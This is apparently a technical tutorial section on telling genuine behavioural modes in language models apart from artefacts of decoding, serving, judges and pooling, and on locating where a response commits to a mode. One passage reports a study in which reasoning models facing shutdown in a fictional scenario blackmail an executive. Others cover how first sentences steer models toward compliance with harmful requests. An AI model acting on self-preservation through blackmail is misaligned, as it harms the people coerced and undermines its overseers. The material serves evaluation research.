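To check for decoding artefacts, the evaluator samples at temperature 1 with top-p switched off, which gives the model's own distribution, and again at the settings that users get. If a mode appears only at temperature 2, the decoding setting produced it. If it appears at 1 but not at 0.5, it belongs to the model and the lower setting hides it. The evaluator has to measure each mode's share at other temperatures rather than calculate it, because they rarely know how many tokens the choice between modes involves.

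### Length limits

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens in a response, and the cap can create an extra mode. If lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 tokens and the cap is 500, about 29% of responses stop exactly at the cap and form a second peak there. Responses that are cut off before they reach the answer may also be scored as failures or refusals by a judge. In a reasoning model, the reasoning can use up all the tokens and leave no visible response.

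The evaluator can identify cut responses from the recorded reason for stopping. The evaluator can then double the cap, which in this example reduces the share of cut responses to 8%, or let the model continue them from where they stopped. Discarding them is risky because full instructions for something harmful are usually longer than a refusal, so the discarded samples could contain most of a harmful mode.

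### Different responses to identical requests at temperature 0

As the first section explained, responses can differ at temperature 0 because the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same hardware and got identical results every time, which counts against the common explanation that responses differ because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

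Thinking Machines then asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". All 1,000 responses were identical when the model ran on software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model.

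Such splits occur only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the log-probabilities of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05. But rare changes add up over a long response. When a small model solved school mathematics problems, 53.8% of its responses differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes.

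The share of a mode at temperature 0 therefore does not estimate its probability under the model. "Queens" and "New York City" were probably almost tied, and the ratio of 992 to 8 mainly reflects how often the server load favoured each. Rounding still shifts the probabilities at higher temperatures, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, but the shift is usually small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the log-odds for the 16-bit format bfloat16, enough to move a token from 10% to 10.8%. A clear second mode at a temperature of 1 therefore needs another explanation.

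The typical sign of this artefact is a group of responses that share a long opening and then split at a token where two options are nearly tied. Fixing the random seed does not remove it, because a seed controls only the random draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). An evaluator who runs the model can use batch-invariant software or 32-bit arithmetic, which gave no changes in the same 32,640 steps. Testing several text lengths is important. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical effect with 512-token texts at any of three batch sizes, but with 384-token texts, about 54% of steps were affected at batch sizes of 8 and 16, and none at 32.

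### Faulty servers: Anthropic's 2025 postmortem

Server faults can have much larger effects than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes the three faults mentioned in the first section, which had overlapped during the previous weeks.

The first began on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a longer context. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups. Some users therefore got one degraded response after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used the coding product Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. According to Anthropic,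 the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault was a wrong setting, introduced on August 25, on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

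The third involved decoding. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and could even make it discard the most likely token. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and it could depend on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. The bug stayed hidden until August, when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 might also have been affected.

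Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

Sticky routing is a particular problem when looking for modes, because a session that reaches a faulty server stays there. Suppose this happens to 16% of sessions. An evaluator who draws 100 samples in one session has an 84% chance of seeing no faulty responses and a 16% chance of seeing only faulty ones. If the evaluator instead draws one response from each of 100 separate sessions, about 16 will be faulty, and they may look like a genuine minority behaviour. A mode concentrated in particular sessions, dates or providers suggests a serving fault. To check for one, the evaluator can collect new samples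 from many sessions, on several days and from more than one provider, and compare the mode's share across them. If a mode disappears everywhere after a certain date, the cause may instead be a new model version, so the version log is also worth checking.

### Product changes and shared model names

Users often reach a model through a product that adds instructions, trims the conversation and chooses settings. The three changes to Claude Code mentioned in the first section were of this kind, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details:

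| Change | Period in 2026 | Affected use |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at the default setting |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in sessions resumed after an hour's idleness |
| Instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

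The API was unaffected, so an evaluator who sampled through it with a fresh context each time would have seen none of these effects. Anthropic's own staff could not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

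InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found a shift from researching a problem first to editing code first. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit. An evaluator can check for a product artefact by running the same prompts through the API and the product, including resumed sessions as well as new ones.

One model name can also stand for several models. ChatGPT's GPT-5 launched in 2025 with a router that sent some requests to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. If a router sends 20% of requests to a model that always complies and the rest to one that always refuses, the service has two behavioural modes, though each model has only one. Outputs from the same open model can also differ between the companies that serve it, as the audits in the previous section found. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect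 Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions performance differences consistent with different prompt templates, numerical precision and serving software.

Routing often leaves other traces, such as changes in the time to the first token, the writing style or the system fingerprint, which may occur together with the change in behaviour. The best check is to request each underlying model by its exact version name. If the service does not allow this, the evaluator can group responses by fingerprint or time to the first token and apply the tests for a change of served model from the previous section. Total response time is a poor guide because it also depends on the length of the answer.

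### Judges that favour certain numbers

A judge model can produce two peaks in its scores even when the quality of the responses varies smoothly. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), 26 judge models and three human examiners graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination on a scale from 0 to 10 in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect a fail or a pass, although its written explanations were coherent legal analyses. Other graders gave the same answers scores in between, so the gap came from how Haiku used the scale.

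Many judges give certain numbers disproportionately often. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 responses on different scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0 (58.5% of the time). Converted to a range of 0 to 100, a 7.0 becomes 80, so many responses that had looked perfect now looked flawed. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to an excellent response largely solved the problem for mathematics, where the share of scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

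The preferences differ between models. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures them by asking judges for random numbers, with nothing to score. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both extremes, and Qwen and Mistral often chose 1. A judge like Gemma could create two false peaks. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes a tendency to avoid extremes, which could merge two real peaks. Adding a description of the scoring task changed the preferences considerably, so the evaluator should measure them with the actual task.

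If the peaks come from the judge, they tend to appear at the same numbers for unrelated prompts and to move when the scale changes. To check this, the evaluator can rescore the same responses with another judge and another scale. A more direct test is to have the judge score a series of responses written to rise gradually in harmfulness. If the judge gives only low and high scores, the evaluator cannot tell from its scores whether the real data has a gap.

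Thresholds have a similar effect. If harmfulness scores form one bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a threshold of 5 labels half of the responses harmful, which suggests two kinds of response. Moving the threshold reveals the mistake, as in the first section's heavy-tail example. Raising it to 6 reduces the harmful share to 31%.

A gap in the rubric can split scores into two groups. On three of the bar examination answers, one human examiner gave scores of 1 or 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. The candidates had reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive law, and the official rules did not cover how to grade that. Pooling the three examiners' scores would produce two groups for the same answers, so evaluators should plot each rater's scores separately before combining them.

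### Judge noise

Judges can also give the same output different scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each under identical conditions. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of the outputs, but scores for the same output differed by as much as 25 points.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times for each of 29 tasks which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the task. Some of this disagreement may come from a preference for the response shown first, because the order varied at random between trials. The evidence that the tasks form two groups is weak, although Yagubyan calls the distribution of disagreement rates across tasks "highly bimodal". About 30% of the tasks had no disagreement,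 the median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and 28% of tasks had rates above 20%. A single peak at zero with a long tail would also fit these figures.

Scoring noise is most misleading when the mode is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge detects nine of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 29 responses, of which 20 are harmless. If the errors are independent, rescoring the flagged responses twice and keeping only those flagged all three times removes nearly all 20 and leaves about seven of the nine harmful ones. But if something in the text causes the error, such as a harmful request quoted in a refusal, the judge may repeat it each time.

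*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same difference between noise and bias in essay scoring. For 11 judges, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores came from sampling the judge at a temperature of 0.7, but the judges' average severity hardly changed at temperature 0. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 therefore reduces noise without correcting a systematic error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that repeated scoring also does not show how much the score depends on the instruction's wording. The evaluator should therefore also paraphrase the instruction, and have a person read the flagged responses and a random sample of the others.

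### Pooled conditions

Pooling prompts, languages or dates can create artificial modes, just as pooling models did in the first section. Suppose a model refuses a request in 95% of English samples and 5% of Korean samples. Each language has one dominant behaviour and a rare exception, but when equal numbers of samples are pooled, half of the responses are refusals and the model seems evenly divided. The difference between the languages accounts for 81% of the pooled variance.

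The language of the judge's instructions can also affect its scores. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score English responses on an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. It gave the maximum 33.9% of the time with English instructions, 21.9% with Korean, 14.3% with Chinese and 38.7% with Japanese. Pooling scores from judges instructed in different languages could create a difference between languages even if the model behaved the same in all of them.

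Pooling can also hide modes. If scores for English responses peak at 2 and 6 and scores for Korean responses peak at 4 and 8, each peak with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled distribution is almost flat between 3 and 7. Testing the pooled scores for multiple peaks would probably miss a split that is clear within each language.

To check whether pooling created the modes, the evaluator can repeat the analysis within each condition. If the modes persist within a single prompt, language and date, pooling did not create them. If each condition has only one mode, the evaluator has found a difference between conditions, which may matter just as much but needs a different explanation. A mode can seem to vanish when only 20 samples remain in each condition, so small groups need care.

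### Matching the check to the artefact

| Artefact | Signature in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Share changes gradually with the setting | Sample at a temperature of 1 and at users' settings |
| Top-p | Behaviour appears or vanishes abruptly | Switch top-p off |
| Length limit | Many responses end at exactly the same length | Read the stop reasons and raise the limit |
| Rounding at temperature 0 | Long shared opening, then a split at a near-tie | Use batch-invariant software or 32-bit arithmetic |
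| Faulty server | Mode concentrated in some sessions, dates or providers | Repeat across sessions, days and providers |
| Product change | Mode present in the product but not the API | Run the same prompts through both |
| Routing between models | Delay, style or fingerprint changes with the behaviour | Request each model by its exact version |
| Judge's favourite numbers | Peaks at the same scores for unrelated prompts | Change the judge and the scale, and score a graded series |
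| Threshold | Share depends strongly on the cut-off | Keep the full scores and move the cut-off |
| Judge noise | Label changes when the judge scores the same text again | Rescore, paraphrase the instruction and read the responses |
| Pooling | Each condition has only one mode | Analyse every condition separately |

Two causes can act together. For example, a faulty server may produce odd responses, and the judge's scoring then exaggerates the difference into a separate peak. The remaining checks are therefore worth running even after one check explains part of the pattern.

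### When users meet the artefact

An artefact of decoding or serving can still cause harm, because users receive the affected responses. For example, patients may follow dangerous medical advice even if the model gives it only on a misconfigured server. Once the company identifies the cause, it can repair the server instead of retraining the model. Scoring and pooling artefacts normally affect only the evaluator's data, but a judge's errors also affect users if the product uses the same judge to decide which responses to block.

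The evaluator should also consider settings other than the default. A company may use a top-p of 0.9 in its own app, which hides a rare harmful behaviour, but let developers switch top-p off through the API. Most users then never see the behaviour, but anyone who looks for it through the API can find it. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot control decoding, so a determined user can still elicit a harmful mode that appears only at an unusual temperature.

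## Finding where a response settles into a mode

Once an evaluator has ruled out artefacts, branching can show where in a response the sampled tokens lead it into one mode or another. The evaluator cuts a finished response partway through and has the model continue the text before the cut many times at the original settings. Repeating this at successive cuts gives a curve of each outcome's share against the length of text kept.

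Suppose a model refuses a request in 20% of samples, and the evaluator branches from three of the refusals:

| Share of the response kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations that refuse, response A | 20% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Response B | 20% | 35% | 52% | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| Response C | 20% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 20% | 100% |

Response A settles into refusal within its first fifth, and continuations from later cuts remain refusals, as expected if the mode is persistent. Response B moves into refusal gradually. Response C could still have ended with or without a refusal after four-fifths of the text, so its refusal depended on something in the last fifth.

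All three curves had to rise from 20% to 100% because the evaluator selected responses that ended in refusal, and the outcome is fixed once a response is complete. Before any token, the chance of refusal equals the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so over all samples the curves neither rise nor fall on average. The evidence for a persistent mode therefore comes from how early a curve settles rather than from its rise.

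Branching also requires random sampling. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, if the model always takes the most likely token, a continuation reproduces the rest of the original response. A constant outcome then can't show when the model settled.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) applied branching to refusals. They gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five final answers from each chain. On some prompts, the answers differed between chains but hardly at all within a chain, so the chain largely determined the outcome. They took 32 such prompts, cut the chains after each sentence, and sampled ten continuations from each cut. The outcome often settled after the first sentence in a small Llama model trained on outputs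 from DeepSeek-R1, but more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. These prompts were selected because their chains diverged, so refusals in general may behave differently.

### The theory of critical windows

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, explain such settling by treating generation as sampling from a mixture. Each component contains the complete responses of one kind, such as safe or harmful ones. As the text grows, it gives more information about which component the response will belong to. Bayes' rule describes the effect of each new token on the odds between modes A and B:

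new odds = old odds × P(token | A, text so far) / P(token | B, text so far)

Suppose the odds between modes A and B are even, and the next token has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. The odds become 50 to 1 in favour of A, so the probability of A rises to 98%. If A had started with a probability of 1%, the same token would raise it only to 34%, and a second token with the same ratio would raise it to 96%. If each token were only 1.2 times as likely under A, it would take 22 such tokens to go from even odds to 98%. A response can therefore settle suddenly or gradually, depending on how quickly the wording of the two modes diverges.

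A critical window is a short stretch of the response in which the mixture narrows from a wider group of responses to a smaller one. The main theorem describes what happens if you cut a response from the smaller group and let the model finish it. For example, the smaller group might be stories about cats and the wider one stories about any pet. The theorem has two conditions:

- The text before the cut looks almost the same for cat stories as for pet stories in general.
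- The text before the cut almost always distinguishes pet stories from all other stories.

If both hold, the new endings will cover roughly the model's usual range of pet stories. They need not be about cats, but almost all will be about pets.

The theorem measures similarity by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If it is at most ε in the first condition and at least 1 − ε² in the second, the distance between the resampled responses and the wider group is at most

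ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the weight of everything outside the wider group divided by the weight of the group itself. The proof adds two errors. Resampling cannot make cat stories and pet stories easier to tell apart than their openings already were, which accounts for the first ε. The rest comes from the small chance that a pet story's opening leads to a different kind of story.

The theorem does not assume that the components have any particular shape, and it covers the diffusion models that generate images. But it does not guarantee that any cut meets both conditions, and the bound can be too loose to be useful for rare modes. With ε at 0.05, the bound is 0.085 for a group with half of the samples. For a group with 1% of them, W is 99 and the bound is about 3.6, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. The theorem also does not show that modes exist, since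 any way of sorting responses into kinds defines a mixture.

Li, Karan and Chen first checked the theory on a case where the windows are known. They had Llama 3.1 8B fill in five blanks, each with two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The chance of getting the original answers again jumped exactly where the text first revealed each choice. They then tested three models on seven reasoning benchmarks, using 400 questions per benchmark and 100 continuations per cut. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On MATH, 17% to 42% of responses had a critical window, depending on the model.

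Llama's responses with critical windows were 15 to 73 percentage points less accurate than its other responses, depending on the benchmark. This does not show that sudden settling causes errors. If a model gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time, the curve for that answer starts at 90% and cannot jump by 50 points unless it falls first. Critical windows will therefore be more common on questions where the model is unsure, and its accuracy is probably lower on those questions anyway.

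### From Forking Paths to Forking Fast

The method of branching at every token comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated one response to each question by always taking the most likely token. At every position, they then tried each token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of outcomes at position t is

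o_t = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × o_{t,w}

where o_{t,w} is the distribution of outcomes among continuations that start with token w.

One study tested GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. At that point the model wrongly named Mia Sara as an actress born on a certain date, and almost every continuation from then on gave her as the answer. Some shifts in the most likely answer occurred at less obvious tokens, such as an opening bracket in a mathematics problem.

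Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used change-point detection to find forks automatically. This method divides a series into segments and looks for abrupt changes between them. Their Bayesian version compared a model with no change points to a model with at least one, and they required odds above 9 to 1 in favour of a change. The share of responses with a change point was 0% for a coin-flip puzzle, 7% for story generation and 63% for a task about joining the last letters of names.

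A simpler version shows how change-point detection works. Suppose an evaluator samples 20 continuations at each of ten cuts, and the refusal counts are 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 15, 16, 14, 17 and 16. A constant refusal rate of 51% gives a log-likelihood of −138.6. Allowing one change after the fifth cut, from 24% to 78%, raises it to −107.8. The gain of 30.8 far exceeds the BIC penalty of 5.3 for two extra parameters, the second rate and the position of the change. Adding a second change would raise the log-likelihood by less than 1, so the data support only one.

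Branching at every token takes a lot of sampling, about a million tokens per response in the original analysis. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of that sampling is necessary. An AI agent, Silico, did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The data took 1.77 billion tokens to collect, from two 8-billion-parameter models answering 100 multiple-choice questions. Branches started at every token for an ordinary Llama model and at every sentence for a reasoning model, with 200 continuations for each likely next token.

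Most of the jaggedness in curves from small samples was sampling noise. The noise shrank almost exactly with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many continuations. With 1,000 continuations, the curves were smooth except at a few forking points. Neighbouring cuts between forks therefore give nearly the same result, and an analyst can pool them. The method in *Forking Fast* first finds change points, then averages nearby results within each segment but never across a change point. With cuts every four tokens, five continuations with smoothing were as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 were as accurate as about 100. With 100 continuations, smoothing did not improve accuracy.

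The savings are smaller where an evaluator most needs accuracy:

- **Spacing:** With 30 continuations, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 with cuts every four tokens to 0.159 with cuts every 16, measured by total variation distance. Wider spacing hardly raised it further, because the analysis had already missed the forks.
- **Large forks:** Smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw data at the largest forks, where the outcome distribution changed by at least 0.20.
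- **Uncertainty:** The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it. The paper recommends using the estimates without the intervals.

The study covers only short multiple-choice answers, so the savings may differ for long or open-ended responses.

### Resampling sentences of reasoning

For long chains of thought, whole sentences are more practical units than tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 attempts by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at ten hard mathematics problems. The researchers drew 100 continuations from the start of each sentence. To measure a sentence's effect, they compared outcomes when the model wrote that sentence with outcomes when it wrote something else there. They ignored replacements with much the same meaning, since these would make an important sentence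 look unimportant. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had the largest effects.

Forcing the model to answer immediately at each cut gives a different result, in which calculations appear to matter most. One problem asked how many binary digits a certain number has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That decision greatly raised the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer there did not reveal its importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore separates whether a model can answer correctly if asked now from whether its answer stays correct at every later cut, and only the latter concerns settling.

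Removing a sentence may also have little effect because the model expresses the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain. They used a fictional scenario where a model about to be shut down can blackmail an executive, and studied 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. These results are evidence that the written statements about survival did not drive the blackmail, but they do not rule out an unwritten motive.

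Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored them. When the researchers instead sampled many sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, some insertions eliminated the blackmail. An evaluator who tests a fork with handwritten text could therefore wrongly conclude that the sentence at that point does not matter.

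### A practical recipe

The evaluator should start from randomly chosen samples of each suspected mode, because a response made of the most likely tokens, like those used in the Forking Paths studies, may never enter a rare mode. The evaluator also needs a service that can continue a partly written response, including any chain of thought.

The following budget is for one response of 1,000 tokens with a fork near the middle. It assumes that continuations are about as long as the text they replace:

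| Step | Cuts | Continuations per cut | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut every 100 tokens | 9 | 20 | 90,000 |
| Cut at each sentence within the interval where the outcomes change most | 4 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Draw new continuations just before and just after the suspected fork | 2 | 200 | 200,000 |

The total is 490,000 tokens for one response, or 4.9 million for ten. Drawing 30 continuations at every token would take about 15 million for one response. The smaller search can miss a change that reverses between two of the initial cuts, so extra cuts are useful around any passage that looks like a decision.

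The last step is necessary because the largest change in a noisy curve is often due to chance. Suppose the true refusal rate is 50% throughout, and the evaluator draws 20 continuations at each of ten cuts. About half the time, at least one pair of neighbouring cuts will differ by 30 percentage points or more. With 200 new continuations on each side of one suspected fork, the standard error of the difference is at most 5 points, so a real change of 20 points would be clear. Only the new data give an unbiased estimate of the size of the change, as with prompts chosen for their early results.

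The change in outcomes at a true fork should also persist at later cuts. If the refusal rate jumps at one cut and returns to its old level at the next, the jump was probably noise, although a model can also reverse a real decision. To find which token matters, the evaluator can force each likely alternative at the fork and compare the outcomes. High uncertainty about the next token is not enough to identify a fork, because the alternatives may mean the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which a method based on uncertainty alone would wrongly flag.

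For agents, branching means restoring files, accounts and other parts of the environment as well as the text. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after opening a test file but failed in a branch where it opened the documentation instead. The paper notes that a single pair of runs cannot establish what caused the difference. If each run had a 50% chance of success whichever file the agent opened, this result would occur a quarter of the time.

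When the possible outcomes have fixed wording, the evaluator doesn't need to sample continuations. At each cut, Zhang and colleagues computed the probability that a small Qwen model would write each of two verdicts next, and took the log-odds between them. In simple arithmetic tasks, the preference settled on the eventual verdict an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, and it also settled early on some wrong verdicts. This method takes far less computation than drawing hundreds of continuations, but the result depends on the exact wording of the verdicts. It also measures which verdict the model would give now, so it can miss a plan that will change the verdict later, as forced answers did in the binary-digits problem.

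### When the text itself carries the mode

A mode can result from the words already written, without any lasting internal state (see the first section). The curve from branching would look the same with or without such a state.

Copying part of a response into a different prompt can show how much that text alone influences the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied successively longer parts of each into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Since the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the hint's influence must have come through the copied reasoning.

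Yamaguchi and colleagues moved first sentences from one model to another. On a request about identity theft, a Llama model complied almost fully when the first sentence had it "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, with an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. When the first sentence noted that "someone is asking me", it refused in all 15 continuations. In a Qwen model, the same sentences gave average scores of 1.00 and 0.13. Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which may explain why they reacted alike. Using a model with different training would better test whether the text alone is enough to produce compliance or refusal.

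If the other model does not stay in the mode, the original model may have a distinctive internal state, or it may just have learned to continue such text differently. Deciding between these explanations requires access to the original model's activations.

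## Testing whether an internal state lies behind a mode

Anyone who runs an open model can read its activations. At each position in a text, these depend only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that position, so if the prompt is identical and the arithmetic is exact, the activations before the first sampled token are the same in every sample. They can encode that the model will refuse in 20% of samples, but they cannot encode which samples will be refusals, because that depends on random draws the program has not yet made.

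### What activations can encode

If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₜ are the tokens sampled so far, the activations are

hₜ = f(x, y₁, …, yₜ)

where f stays the same from sample to sample. Two samples can have different activations only once their tokens differ. From then on their activations always differ, if only because the wording does, so a difference between refusals and other responses is not in itself evidence of an internal state.

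The formula also means that activations contain no information about the outcome beyond what the weights, the prompt and the text so far already imply. An internal state would instead be a simplification. Many different openings would lead to nearly the same pattern of activations, and that pattern would largely determine how the response continues:

P(mode | x, y₁, …, yₜ) ≈ P(mode | s)

Here s is a summary of the activations that takes only a few values. If no such summary exists, the outcome depends on details of the text that have nothing in common inside the model.

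Activations before the first token carry information about the range of possible answers. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, recorded a Qwen model's activations as it read a prompt and used them to forecast the average activations of its answers. They trained on 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each. On new prompts from the same collection, their best forecast of how much the answers would vary had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the actual variation. When they predicted behaviours such as deception directly from the prompt's activations, all four answers to a prompt received the same score, so the score can show that a prompt is risky but not which answers will be deceptive.

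### Reasoning models, agents and numerical noise

Reasoning models follow the same rule, although their activations can differ before the first visible word of the answer. The first sampled token is the first token of the chain of thought, and the chains have usually diverged by the time the answer begins. If the service hides the chain, two conversations can look identical to the user even though the text in the model's context differs.

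An agent's activations can differ across runs even when it has written the same words, because its context also includes search results, files and error messages. A mode may therefore begin with a change in the agent's environment. The evaluator can check this by recording all the tool outputs from one run and replaying them in others.

Rounding is an exception, but its effect is too small to produce a clear mode at a temperature of 1 (see the section on artefacts). The usual measure of prediction is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sample with the behaviour gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If one token decided the mode, even a perfect reading of the rounding noise (a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the log-odds) would give an AUROC of only about 0.52. For near-ties at temperature 0, the activations could predict the outcome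 perfectly even though the server's load caused it.

### A secret word that the model does not store

In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied language models as hosts in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning after each turn, so a word chosen there is gone by the next guess.

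A model that sees only the public conversation provably cannot host Hangman properly. Suppose the model has shown six blanks, which fit both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses Z. The correct reply is no for "planet" and yes for "puzzle". The model sees the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of answering yes is the same and it cannot be right for both words.

The proof needs one qualification, because a host that always chose "planet" would answer consistently without storing anything. The word would follow from the prompt. The model still cannot choose a word that varies from game to game but stays fixed within each game. The same restriction applies to modes, since the prompt alone can fix one behaviour for all samples but not different behaviours for different samples.

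In the experiment, a simple program played four turns against each model and then copied the conversation into separate branches. One branch asked the model to reveal its word. Each of the others asked whether the word was a particular candidate, with five candidates in all, including the revealed word. All of them were meant to fit the clues so far. A game counted as consistent only if the model had not given the word away, confirmed the word it revealed and rejected the rest. Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games per condition at a temperature of 0.3:

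| What the model could see from earlier turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Conversation and its own earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Conversation and a private note, updated each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The models were usually consistent when they could reread the word, so they were not simply bad at hangman. Results were weaker in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. Keeping the reasoning raised consistency from 14% to 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only from 12% to 16% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

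Baldelli and colleagues also tested commercial chatbots. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the user guessed the letter A on the next turn, the model answered no, reasoning from the word "JUNGLE".

The same limit applies to a harmful mode that lasts several turns. If the interface discards the reasoning, the model has to rebuild the mode on each turn from the text that remains. An evaluator who suspects a hidden plan can run the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning. If the behaviour persists only when the reasoning stays in the context, the plan was in the reasoning text.

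### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Evidence for an internal state gets stronger as it rules out more alternatives:

| Finding | Alternative it rules out |
|---|---|
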